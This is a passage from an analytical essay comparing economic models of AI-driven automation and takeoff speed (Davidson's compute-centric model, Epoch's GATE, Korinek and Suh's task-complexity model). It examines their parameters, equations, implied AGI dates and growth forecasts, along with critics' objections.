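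Faster compute growth matters less in the interactive model than in the arithmetic, partly because the original settings already include a surge of investment once AI can do 6% of tasks, so compute doesn't keep growing at 2.5 times a year. The model also limits the largest training run to a tenth of the available computing capacity, and once a run reaches that limit, rapid growth has to come from another source. This probably explains why, with faster growth alone, the model gives a later date than the arithmetic.

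Constant twelvefold annual growth is also doubtful over many OOMs. About five of the nine OOMs to 10³⁶ would have to come from physical computation, which would take training runs well past 10²⁹ FLOP, where the analyst expected energy supply to become a constraint. Reaching 2 × 10³² is less exposed to such limits, but the time it takes still depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Critics think Epoch's estimate does not separate better algorithms from other improvements. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3, and physical computation still grows fourfold, the 5.3 OOMs to 2 × 10³² take 6.8 years instead of 4.9.

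For the published forecasts, the analyst built three scenarios outside the interactive model and let growth slow down in two of them:

- The central scenario, with the settings above, gives full automation in 2027 or 2028.
- The aggressive scenario assumes that AI could already automate 10% of research tasks and that only 4.5 OOMs separate 1% from 100%. Full automation then arrives by the end of 2026.
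- The conservative scenario assumes a current share of 1% and a distance of 8 OOMs, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ eFLOP. It also slows both kinds of progress sharply, and full automation arrives around 2035.

The average forecast was 2030. Each scenario moves all of its inputs in the same direction, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of any one input. Readers of the original model also disagreed about the direction of its errors. Kannegieter reviewed it at length and gave five arguments for later dates.

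All these dates concern what AI can do. In Davidson's simulations, growth of world output passed 30% a year about two years before full automation. If that lead carried over, the update would imply growth that fast by late 2026, less than two years after its publication. Firms would have to adopt AI almost immediately, which Davidson did not expect. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that AI would take about 3 years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them, but that its use would take about 10 years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that AI systems remain under human control. Faster growth in compute does not by itself shorten the time adoption takes, so the date of faster economic growth should move less than the date of AGI.

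### Making only the last tasks harder

A critic of Davidson's model asked what happens if the hardest tasks need more compute but the easier ones don't. This is worth considering because large language models might be enough for the first 20% of cognitive tasks, while the rest might need large amounts of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. AlphaStar, which learned to play the computer game StarCraft II this way, used about 10,000 times as much training compute as the language model GPT-1, although the two networks were about the same size.

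The critic represented this with the variant from the previous section. In that variant, AGI requires 10³⁹ eFLOP, the FLOP gap is 7 OOMs, and the easiest tasks need less compute than before. Investment surges earlier, which speeds up progress, so even the 20% milestone arrives sooner, although it still requires 10³² eFLOP. But takeoff lengthens to about 8.6 years, from 3.5 in the critic's summary of the original results.

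The critic found this troubling because the new information was only about the hardest tasks. Learning that an AI needs more training than expected to run a company says nothing about whether AI can handle routine correspondence, but in the model it makes correspondence easier to automate. To remove this effect, the critic rewrote the automation function so that the requirements below 20% stay at fixed fractions of the requirement for 20%. With this change, the surge of investment keeps its original date and takeoff lasts 11 years.

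The opposite case shows that the same assumption can also move the date of AGI. Suppose AI needs 10³² eFLOP to do 20% of tasks, and an algorithmic trick then lets it do the rest with hardly any more compute. In Davidson's formula, the gap shrinks to almost nothing, so every task, even the easiest, requires about 10³² eFLOP. Investors therefore wait three years longer, and full automation comes only a little over one year earlier than in the default settings. In the critic's version, the easy tasks keep their old requirements and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. Both versions use the same requirements for 20% and for all tasks, but their dates for AGI differ by about two years.

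The critic acknowledged that the rewritten function ignores Davidson's defence of the formula. The defence is that the spacing of tasks above 20% is a guide to the spacing below. But the critic treated the gap as a separate parameter because tasks may be more tightly packed in one range than in another. Davidson's defence seems reasonable when a modeller has no other information about the easy tasks. It is less convincing now that people can observe which easy tasks AI can do.

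The critic's function also has a hidden assumption that, for any gap of 4 OOMs or more, the requirement for 50% of tasks is about half a percent of the AGI requirement, or 2.3 OOMs below it. When the AGI requirement rises to 10³⁹ eFLOP, the requirement for 50% of tasks therefore rises from 10³³·⁷ to 10³⁶·⁷, compared with 10³⁵ in Davidson's formula. Systems of intermediate ability then arrive later and help less with reaching AGI, which probably accounts for much of the longer takeoff. The critic offered the function only to expose Davidson's assumptions, and it does that well, but the 11-year estimate is no more reliable than the 8.6-year one.

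The critic also objected to general conclusions that Davidson drew from his experiments with the model. One was that, for a given AGI requirement, a slower takeoff makes AGI arrive earlier. The critic found a counterexample in the model by widening the gap to 7 OOMs, making research tasks harder to substitute for one another (ρ of −1.25 instead of −0.5) and switching off the trade-off between training and running computation. With these settings, takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later. A modeller might well change them together, because whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate could also make AI labour a poor replacement for human researchers.

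Davidson also concluded that takeoff will last more than ten years only if AGI is very hard to develop, having found it difficult to get such a long takeoff in the model if AGI requires less than about 10³⁸ FLOP. The critic described a world in which the first tasks are easy to automate, but later ones can't be automated until good training data is available, and disappointed investors withdraw. Takeoff could then be long even if AGI needs only a moderate amount of compute. Davidson's model assumes that investment rises once AI proves useful, so varying its settings can't provide evidence against this possibility.

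### Kokotajlo's lower threshold

When Davidson released the model, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a much lower AGI requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ eFLOP, with a FLOP gap of 2 orders of magnitude and returns to software research of 2.5 instead of 1.25. With these settings, AI can do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress becomes explosive in mid-2028. Kokotajlo's later forecasts with the AI Futures Project use automated AI research as the milestone.

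Kokotajlo's reasons for the optional changes were that a lower AGI requirement probably means a smaller gap, and that Davidson had halved the returns to software that the data suggested. Davidson agreed that a lower requirement points to a smaller gap. He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 40% with a median requirement of 10³¹, compared with about 25% with his own median of 10³⁶. Higher returns would also solve a problem in the 2025 update, because with returns of 2.5, research inputs would have to grow by only about 55% a year, instead of 140%, for algorithms to become three times as efficient each year.

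Almost two years earlier, Kokotajlo had written a story about the coming five years with a median requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ in mind. He chose the model's settings, including that requirement, to see whether it would reproduce the story. The match shows that Davidson's model can represent Kokotajlo's expectations, but it isn't independent support for them.

The 2025 update arrived at almost the same date, but this agreement doesn't support the date either. The update's requirement is about 670 times as high as Kokotajlo's, and it reaches 2028 only because it assumes much faster growth in compute. If compute does grow 12-fold a year, Kokotajlo's requirement would give a date well before 2028.

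Kokotajlo's settings also illustrate the critic's complaint. Raising the compute requirement for all tasks from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³³ and the gap from 2 to 5 OOMs also raises the requirement for 20% of tasks. But it lowers the requirement for 6% of tasks, where the surge of investment begins, from about 10²⁶·⁸ to 10²⁶·⁴ eFLOP, so a modeller who became more pessimistic about both the requirement for all tasks and the gap would expect the surge sooner.

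### Whether a small share can identify a distant threshold

The AGI requirement inferred in the 2025 update depends only weakly on the share of tasks that AI can do today. If the gap is 4 OOMs and current systems have 10²⁷ eFLOP, a share of 1% implies a requirement of about 10³²·⁹, and a share of 10% implies about 10³¹·⁹. A tenfold difference in the estimated share therefore moves the requirement by only one OOM, or eleven months at the faster growth rate.

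The result is so stable because Davidson's function rises steeply at the start. Going from no automation to 5% of tasks takes less than a fourfold increase in compute. Almost any small positive share therefore places current systems near the onset of automation, about 6 OOMs below AGI, a distance that comes from the assumed gap. A current share of 2.5% implies a requirement of 10²⁸·⁴ eFLOP with a gap of 1 OOM and 10³⁸·⁴ with a gap of 8 OOMs. Davidson considered both gaps plausible, and the two requirements are more than nine years apart even if effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

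The next table shows the results of Davidson's function for four combinations of requirement and gap. The dates are again based on a start at the end of 2024, 12-fold growth each year and no feedbacks.

| AGI requirement (eFLOP) | FLOP gap (OOMs) | Share of tasks AI can do at 10²⁷ eFLOP | Date of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁹ (Kokotajlo) | 2 | 9% | 2027 |
| 2 × 10³² (2025 update) | 4 | 6% | late 2029 |
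| 10³⁶ (Davidson), wider gap | 6.3 | 2.5% | 2033 |
| 10³⁶ (Davidson), default gap | 4 | 0% | 2033 |

The first three combinations fit the range of 1% to 10% the analyst considered plausible. Only Davidson's default doesn't, because automation begins at 10³⁰ eFLOP there. Evidence that AI can already do some useful research is therefore a good reason to reject the default combination, but not to reject a requirement of 10³⁶, since a wider gap explains the evidence equally well. The analyst chose to keep the gap and lower the requirement.

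Davidson had used the same kind of evidence in the other direction, starting from an AGI requirement and using the small economic effect of existing AI to limit the gap. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, he believed that the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks was probably at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. He still made the lower part of the function only half as wide as the upper part, because equal parts would have ruled out some scenarios he wanted users to be able to enter. For example, with equal parts, an AGI requirement of 10³⁰ and a gap of 4 OOMs would have meant that AI could do 1% of tasks at 10²² eFLOP. Developers had already gone far beyond that, yet AI revenues were much too small for a share of 1%.

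Putting Davidson's actual belief back into the function can make full automation come earlier or later, depending on which end the modeller holds fixed. If the AGI requirement stays at 10³⁶, widening the lower part lets AI start helping earlier, and the critic found that full automation then comes a little over two years sooner. If the share is instead fixed at 1% at 10²⁷ eFLOP, widening the lower part raises the AGI requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁵, which delays full automation by almost two years if effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

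A second observation of the share of tasks would help more than a better estimate of the first, because the time between the two depends on the size of the gap. In Davidson's function, going from 2.5% to 10% of tasks takes about 0.4 OOMs of effective compute if the gap is 2 OOMs, 0.9 if it is 4 and 1.4 if it is 6.3. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, those increases take about 5, 10 and 15 months. Telling them apart would require measuring the share of tasks much more precisely than the present range of 1% to 10%. Even a precise measurement would cover only the easy tasks. The last tasks could still need far more compute without any sign of it in the first tenth, as in the critic's end-loaded case.

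## Epoch's GATE: a threshold, a relative gap and a starting share

The dates in Davidson's model and its updates depend on assumed rules for investment, such as a surge in spending once AI can do 6% of tasks. Epoch's *GATE* keeps Davidson's rising curve between two levels of compute but replaces the rules with an imaginary planner. The planner chooses each year how much of the world's output to spend on chips and research, knowing in advance what AI will be able to do at each level of compute. The model therefore produces both the date of AGI and the spending needed to reach it, and readers can compare that spending with what companies actually invest.

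### The automation function

Three parameters determine the automated share *f* at any level of effective compute *C*. They are the AGI training requirement *T* (a letter the paper also uses for the labour composite), the starting share *f*₀, and the FLOP gap Δ in OOMs:

$$f(C)=\begin{cases} f_0 & \text{if } C\le T/10^{\Delta}\\[4pt] f_0+(1-f_0)\,\dfrac{\log_{10}C-(\log_{10}T-\Delta)}{\Delta} & \text{if } T/10^{\Delta}<C\le T\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } C>T\end{cases}$$

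The share stays at its starting value until compute reaches the onset of automation, Δ OOMs below *T*. It then rises by the same amount for each further OOM and reaches 1 at *T*.

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement *T* | 10³⁶·⁵ eFLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ eFLOP |
| Starting share *f*₀ | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance from the largest run at the start of 2025 to *T* | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

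The largest training run at the start of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁵·⁷, so the distance to *T* is 10.8 OOMs. The gap is 0.55 of that distance, or 5.9 OOMs, which places the onset near 10³⁰·⁶ eFLOP. The remaining 90% of tasks are spread evenly over the gap, so each OOM automates about 15% of all tasks. Because the gap is a fraction of the distance to *T*, its size in OOMs changes whenever *T* does, whereas Davidson's gap is a fixed number of OOMs. Davidson's curve also gets steeper towards the end. In his default settings, the last tenth of tasks takes less than half an OOM, compared with two thirds of an OOM in GATE.

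The paper gives the relative gap as 0.55 in its parameter table and worked reasoning, but as 0.52 in the heading above that reasoning. Using 0.52 would move the onset to about 10³⁰·⁹, which matters little. The bigger ambiguity is where the gap starts. The formula that defines the relative gap measures it from the point where AI can do 20% of tasks, but the automation function measures it from the onset, at 10%. Taken literally, the formula gives a gap of 6.7 OOMs and an onset near 10²⁹·⁸. Epoch AI's documentation for the model describes the gap as starting where more compute begins to automate more tasks. This agrees with the automation function, so 10³⁰·⁶ is probably the intended onset.

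### Where the defaults come from

The default for *T* is a rough central estimate from Cotra's work on biological anchors, and the range follows the spread of Cotra's distribution. But Cotra's median was about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, whereas an eFLOP in *GATE* is a FLOP used with 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improved by 70% a year from 2020 to 2025, which is the rate *GATE* assumes for 2025, Cotra's median would be about 10³³·⁸ eFLOP. The default is more than 2.5 OOMs higher. A higher default is defensible, since doing every task is a harder test than speeding up growth tenfold, but *GATE* presents it simply as Cotra's estimate. The requirement of 2 × 10³² that the 2025 update inferred from existing AI systems is below the whole range, and so is Kokotajlo's.

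The starting share is above zero because computation for running AI would have no value to the planner if AI could do no tasks at the outset. Epoch's researchers derived the 10% from two kinds of evidence. Spending on computation had grown from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which corresponds to an automated share of 10% in the model's production function. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo had also found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017.

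Both pieces of evidence concern computers and machines in general, so the 10% is not comparable with Davidson's judgement that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks in 2023. The GATE paper gives an origin for the starting share, but calls it a latent variable, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) singled out the share as a number with no visible origin, although Fradkin suggested that calculators might count.

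The researchers based the gap on forecasts that AI would be able to do many more tasks within a decade. At the trend they used, compute grows by 5 OOMs in a decade, from the largest run of 2025 to about 10³⁰·⁵ eFLOP, which gives the fraction of 0.55. The default gap therefore includes a guess that automation begins to spread about ten years after 2025, and it also depends on the compute trend. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the 2025 update of Davidson's model, 5 OOMs take only about four and a half years. A modeller who kept the ten-year guess but used the faster trend would place the onset almost at *T* itself.

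For the lower end of the range, the researchers supposed that 2 OOMs of compute could take AI from insignificance to half of the economy, which would make the whole gap about 4 of the 11 OOMs. For the upper end, they supposed that automation would begin to rise after only 2 more OOMs, which leaves about 9 of the 11 for the gap. According to Epoch AI, *T*, the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research are among the settings that influence the results most.

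### Using inference in place of training

Davidson's central results left out the trade-off between training and inference, which is the use of computation to run a trained system. In *GATE*, this trade-off is part of the default model. If *C*ₜ is the effective compute of the largest training run and ι is the factor by which developers can increase the computation used to run the system, the capability that enters the automation function is

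$$C=C_t\times\iota^{1/m}$$

The default for *m* is 2, so 2 OOMs of extra inference computation replace 1 OOM of training computation. The maximum ι is 10⁵, so extra inference can replace at most 2.5 OOMs of training. This limit on ι is based on a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that developers could use 2 to 6 OOMs of extra inference to reduce training, depending on the task. GATE allows 4 OOMs for this and adds 1 more because its baseline is a system trained for longer than usual to reduce the computation needed to run it.

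| Automated share | Effective compute needed (eFLOP) | Training run needed with maximum inference (eFLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (onset) | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁸·¹ |
| 0.3 | 10³¹·⁹ | 10²⁹·⁴ |
| 0.5 | 10³³·² | 10³⁰·⁷ |
| 0.7 | 10³⁴·⁵ | 10³²·⁰ |
| 0.9 | 10³⁵·⁸ | 10³³·³ |
| 1 | 10³⁶·⁵ | 10³⁴·⁰ |

With maximum inference, automation can start after a training run only about 230 times as large as the largest at the start of 2025. The model assumes a computing capacity of 10²⁸ eFLOP a year at that date, which could complete such a run in about fourteen months if the planner used it for nothing else. The planner can do this because the model treats all the world's AI computation as one stock and all training as one continuous run. This helps explain why automation starts within a few years in the simulations, although the researchers chose the gap with a decade in mind.

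Replacing training with inference makes AI labour more expensive. The computation needed to match one human worker for a year on task *i* is

$$R_i=\max\left(1,\frac{f^{-1}(i)}{C_t}\right)^{m}\times 10^{15+9i}$$

Here *f*⁻¹(*i*) is the training compute at which AI can do task *i* without extra inference. If the largest training run has reached that level, only the second factor, the minimum runtime compute, matters. The researchers based the lower end of its range, 10¹⁵ FLOP a year, on character-recognition software from the 1990s. They based the upper end, 10²⁴, on an estimate of the brain's computation, which they raised by one or two orders of magnitude because the brain is very efficient.

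For a task exactly halfway along the line, AI reaches its minimum cost after a training run of 10³³·². One digital worker then needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a year, or about $32 worth of chips at the model's assumed hardware prices for the start of 2025. If the largest run has reached only 10³¹·², which is 2 OOMs short, the cost rises by 4 OOMs and the same digital worker needs about $320,000 worth of chips.

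AI can do the hardest task after a training run of 10³⁴ eFLOP, but each digital worker on that task then uses 10²⁹ eFLOP a year, ten times all the compute assumed to be available for running AI in 2025. Each further tenfold increase in training compute cuts the compute each worker needs a hundredfold. The date of AGI is therefore a poor guide to how much AI labour is available for the last tasks.

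An economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch questioned this part of the model because the formula makes digital workers cheaper as training runs grow, while AI companies generally charge the most per unit of text for their largest systems. Both can be true if a larger system needs far fewer steps to solve a hard problem. The reviewer thought the modellers probably meant this, but wanted an explicit argument or evidence for it.

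### A planner who knows what compute will buy

Each year, the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also decides how much of the existing computation goes to training and how much to running AI. The goal is to maximise the total well-being that people get from consumption, now and in the future:

$$\int_0^\infty u(c_t)\,e^{-(\beta-n)t}\,dt,\qquad u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

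Here *u* is the well-being a person gets from consuming an amount *c*, β is the discount rate of 5% a year and *n* is population growth of 0.25% a year. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A higher η makes the planner less willing to take consumption from people today to benefit much richer people later. The software starts with a guess for every decision over 160 years and adjusts the whole plan until it finds no further improvement. It then reports the first 80 years.

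GATE's planner knows from the start that full automation is possible, how much compute it requires and how large the reward is, so it spends before automation arrives, whereas Davidson's investors wait for AI to prove useful. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, attribute the scale of this spending to the size of the reward. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that value, so achieving it even a few years sooner can justify enormous spending.

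The main restraint is that the price of adding chips rises steeply with the speed of expansion, because factories take around two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers. With the default settings and an initial stock of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, spending $200 billion in a year adds about 1.3 times the existing stock. Spending $25 trillion adds about 5.4 times the stock, so 125 times the money buys only about four times as many chips. Existing hardware also loses 30% of its capacity each year.

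The model also limits algorithmic efficiency to 10,000 times its 2025 level, and progress slows near this limit. A training run of 10³⁶·⁵ eFLOP therefore needs at least 10³²·⁵ physical FLOP. With maximum inference, a run of 10³⁴ eFLOP is enough, but it still needs at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP. The paper cites research suggesting that the time it takes to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. The model omits this constraint, so the planner can pass through this range by spending more.

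The planner decides how fast compute grows, so changing almost any setting can move the date of full automation, even one unrelated to AI, such as the discount rate. When Epoch released *GATE* in March 2025, its researchers reported that the simulated economy could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with cautious assumptions about research.

### Growth on the way to full automation

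In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho reported that growth accelerates long before AI can do everything. With the default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. They had expected explosive growth, but not so early. In the same simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they call far too aggressive to be plausible. Before working through the model, Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of that happening at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that such growth would require large gains across the whole economy, including among people who mine ore by hand or clean houses.

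One reason for the early growth is that digital workers cost almost nothing on the easier tasks. For the task 30% of the way along the line, the minimum needed to run a digital worker is about 50 cents' worth of chips at 2025 prices. The economy can therefore get close to the output ceiling for that share, and growth depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Increasing the share of tasks automated from 10% to 30% raises the ceiling by about half if workers can change tasks and capital stays fixed, enough for a little over two years of growth at 20%.

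The table shows how quickly effective compute has to grow, under the model's defaults, for the ceiling to rise by 30% in a year at three automated shares. The last column shows how much the ceiling grows if spending on training stays constant while chips and algorithms improve at the model's initial rates of 27.5% and 70% a year, which together increase effective compute about 2.2-fold a year.

| Automated share | Annual growth in compute needed for 30% output growth | Output growth with constant spending |
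|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8-fold | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3.1-fold | 19% |
| 0.7 | 2.0-fold | 36% |

The range of 50% to 70% that Potlogea and Ho found thus corresponds to effective compute growing two- to threefold a year. An economy could sustain that growth without the planner's huge budget, but it would reach the range much later. Automating half of all tasks takes a training run 5 orders of magnitude larger than the largest of early 2025, even with maximum inference, and getting there at 2.2-fold growth a year would take about fifteen years. The level of spending therefore affects the date of the acceleration more than the share of tasks at which it happens.

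Potlogea and Ho conclude that Baumol effects restrain growth less than sceptics believe, and that even much stricter bottlenecks usually do not prevent the acceleration. Their simulations support this, but the result depends on rapid growth in compute. If ρ is −5, the strictest value in the model's range, effective compute has to grow almost ninefold a year, instead of threefold, for output to grow by 30% at the halfway point. A planner who devotes a quarter of world output to AI may achieve that for a while. With ordinary budgets, the same bottlenecks would keep growth well below the explosive threshold until much later in the process.

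### Three add-ons that slow the model down

The modellers added three optional features to moderate the default results, which seemed too extreme. The first keeps workers in their original jobs, so people whose tasks AI takes over leave the workforce instead of helping with the remaining tasks. With the default parameters and fixed capital, the ceiling on output is then 1/(1 − *f*), so automating half of all tasks can at most double output. To produce 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks, effective compute has to grow about 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold if workers can move.

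A second feature, the "R&D wedge", reflects how companies capture only part of the value of their research. By default, it divides the effect of research spending, as the planner sees it, by 8. Potlogea and Ho used 10. The planner uses this reduced effect to plan for the entire period and never revises the plan, even if research turns out to be more productive than expected. The sources disagree about whether the wedge also lowers the true returns to research. An appendix to *GATE* describes the economy as still benefiting from the true returns, whereas Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the wedge lowers them too, which makes it a harsher test.

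The third concerns investors who doubt that full automation is possible. It replaces the single automation function with several that follow the same path at first and then level off at different shares. Investors assign a probability to each function and invest according to the average outcome. They discard a function once automation passes the level at which it would have leveled off.

The documentation gives an example in which investors initially see a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80% and a 20% chance that it continues to the end. Once AI can do more than half of all tasks, the first possibility is ruled out, and the documentation divides its 50% equally between the other two, which raises them to 55% and 45%. The paper's own formula instead scales the remaining probabilities in proportion, which gives 60% and 40%. This is the standard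 way to update probabilities, and it leaves investors slightly more doubtful that all tasks will be automated.

With all three features active, Potlogea and Ho find that growth reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. They regard this as evidence that the acceleration is robust.

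This simulation is a weaker test of investors' doubts than it looks. Investors initially see a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it reaches all of them. Once AI passes 30%, they become certain of full automation, so they have no doubts left at 40%. The add-on also assumes that the most optimistic function investors consider is the true one, so if they consider full automation possible at all, it always happens.

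Investors in the model also never doubt the value of *T*. All the functions they consider follow the same curve until they level off, so investors know from the start how much compute each share of tasks needs. The paper treats anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ eFLOP as plausible for full automation. That range spans eight orders of magnitude, which could determine whether an investment pays off in five years or fifty. Real investors face this uncertainty, and it would probably discourage them more than the possibility that AI will stop advancing at a known point.

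### Twenty-five trillion dollars

According to Potlogea and Ho, the best plan in the default simulation invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. *GATE* estimates that major AI companies spent roughly $200 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth as much. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for the Stargate data centres, to be spent over several years, is 2% of the plan's 2025 investment. AI spending would have to rise tenfold from its 2024 level to reach even 2% of world output.

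The add-ons remove little of this difference. The R&D wedge alone hardly changes investment in 2025, probably because it makes research less attractive but doesn't reduce the value of buying chips. Adding investor doubt as well lowers initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or more than $16 trillion. The forecast of 23% growth in 2027 depends on spending of this order from the first year of the simulation, and actual spending in 2025 was far lower.

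Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations. Investors may expect governments to regulate AI or tax its profits heavily, they may be unsure what it will cost to automate physical work, or they may find it hard to take such an unusual future seriously. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho cannot identify the main cause, but they treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI could do.

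The comparison seems at least as informative about the model as about investors. The model's planner knows exactly how much compute AGI requires and acts for the whole world, whereas companies must raise money from people whose estimates of the requirement differ by many orders of magnitude. If the true requirement is 10³⁶·⁵ eFLOP but nobody knows it, modest investment can be sensible. Low actual spending is therefore not strong evidence that investors are making a mistake, and it is a good reason to distrust the model's dates, which depend on the planner's certainty.

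### Objections to the model and Epoch's own warning

The economist who reviewed the paper would recommend it to a leading journal and thought it would become a benchmark for detailed economic models of AI. The reviewer praised the model for separating hardware from software, since a better algorithm improves every existing chip while a better chip design improves only new purchases. The reviewer also welcomed the attention to bottlenecks and physical limits.

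The reviewer's main concern was that ρ never changes, so the relationship between human and AI work stays the same. In reality, AI might first do routine work that makes experienced professionals more productive, and later supervise or replace them. The reviewer suspected that many of the qualitative results could change if ρ varied over time or between parts of the economy. New tasks for humans, which the model leaves out, could have a similar effect.

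Benzell and Fradkin objected to the same parameter for a different reason. The formula requires every pair of tasks to be equally hard to substitute for each other, so the same number must apply to trimming hedges and driving buses as to washing and cutting hair. Fradkin acknowledged that macroeconomists often make this assumption. They also thought the modellers had put too much effort into the production of compute and too little into what compute can do, and they found the shape of the automation curve arbitrary. *GATE* partly supports the point about the curve, since its researchers say they chose the function for convenience and that the model would accept any other.

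Fradkin gave an example of automation that hardly raises output. Software now produces the podcast's transcript almost without help, but without the software there would probably be no transcript. The automation has therefore saved no one any working time, and the show is much the same. In the model, by contrast, every automated task is one that people were already doing and that the rest of the economy needs. If much of what AI automates resembles the transcript, automating a given share of tasks will raise output by less than the model predicts.

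GATE has two large omissions that work in opposite directions. Its tasks include physical work, but its digital workers need only computation and no robots, which makes automation too cheap and probably too early. Technology outside AI never improves in the model, so without further automation, output would eventually grow only as fast as the population, at 0.25% a year. AI also cannot speed up research in medicine or materials. According to the paper, including such research would often produce growth that accelerates without limit, which the optimisation could not handle. Nobody has shown that the two errors are similar in size, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

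Epoch AI says in its documentation that the model's output is not Epoch's forecast. The results depend on the assumptions, and the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. Epoch also says the model probably predicts poorly near and after full automation, partly because training loses its purpose once AI can do every human task. The simulation with all three add-ons produces explosive growth in that same range. The 12% growth at 40% automation is therefore the more useful result of that test, although it is far below the explosive threshold.

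Some results may be mistakes in the calculation. The software searches for the best plan by gradual improvement and can settle on a poor one, especially at extreme settings. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and check that it still holds. Results with a very small gap need the same check, because the automated share then jumps almost at once from its starting level to 1. The model therefore cannot reliably represent the view that AI will have little economic effect until it can do nearly everything.

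## Korinek and Suh: AGI as the most complex task

In *GATE*, the planner can bring AGI forward by spending more on compute. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) instead let AI improve at a constant pace that nobody in the model can change, and focus on the work it has yet to take over. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can, and represent it by the complexity of the hardest task. If a hardest task exists, AI reaches it on a definite date, but if every task has a harder one above it, full automation never comes.

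### Small tasks in order of complexity

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, which a job description might list as one task, counts as many, such as recalling a theory, producing speech and reading a student's expression. They assume that the set of small tasks never changes and that new occupations only combine them in new ways. Under this assumption, a new job such as prompt engineer adds no new tasks. In Davidson's model, by contrast, anyone who expects new tasks that AI cannot do has to raise the AGI requirement.

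The complexity of a task, *i*, is the number of FLOP a machine needs to carry it out. This can differ greatly from how hard the task feels to a person. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great many. The automation index *I* is the highest complexity that machines can handle, and it grows at a constant rate *g*:

$$I_t=I_0\,e^{gt}$$

The automated share is Φ(*I*), the fraction of tasks less complex than *I*. It includes tasks done by ordinary machines, because the model has only one kind of capital. A unit of capital does any task below *I* exactly as well as a unit of labour, and only humans can do the tasks above it.

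Korinek and Suh's measure of complexity, the computation needed to carry out a task, is questionable. Their evidence for a rising frontier includes growth in the computation used to train AI, which *GATE* treats as a separate quantity. Erdil and Besiroglu priced hardware that matches the brain's computation at about $15,000, so if the computation needed to run tasks were the only obstacle, AI could probably do nearly everything already. The frontier must therefore depend on training and algorithms too. Korinek and Suh's model also leaves out differences in running costs by assuming that once a machine can do the hardest task, it does it as cheaply as the easiest.

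### A distribution with an end and one without

Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution for work of unlimited complexity and a power function for work with an upper limit:

$$\Phi(i)=1-i^{-\lambda}\ \ \text{(unbounded)},\qquad \Phi(i)=1-\left(1-\frac{\log i}{\log I_{\max}}\right)^{b}\ \ \text{(bounded)}$$

In the unbounded case, a small λ means a thick tail, with many very complex tasks. The human share, 1 − Φ, shrinks by a constant proportion λ*g* each year and never reaches zero. In the bounded case, *I*max is the complexity of the hardest task. Korinek and Suh set *b* to 1, which spreads tasks evenly over the logarithm of complexity, as *GATE* does between the onset of automation and AGI.

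Korinek and Suh then set *I*max equal to *I*₀*e*^(*gN*), so that the frontier reaches it after *N* years. The date of AGI is therefore an input to the model. The two values of *N*, 20 and 5 years, come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution σ | 0.5 |
| Productivity *A* | 0.5 |
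| Discount rate β | 4% a year |
| Depreciation of capital δ | 10% a year |
| η, how quickly extra consumption loses value | 2 |
| Labour *L* | 1 |
| Starting capital *K* | 4.6 |
| Starting automated share | 0.608 |
| λ*g*, unbounded case | 1% a year |
| *N*, bounded case | 20 or 5 years |

Korinek and Suh chose the starting capital and automated share so that workers initially earn 66% of income. They give no separate value for *g* because only λ*g* and *N* affect the results, so the model does not determine how much compute AGI needs. Over twenty years, compute grows by 3 orders of magnitude if it doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and by 12 if it doubles about every six months, as in recent training runs. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would give 20 orders of magnitude over the same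 period. The same scenario can therefore represent an AGI requirement just beyond current systems or one far above Davidson's.

### When labour stops being scarce

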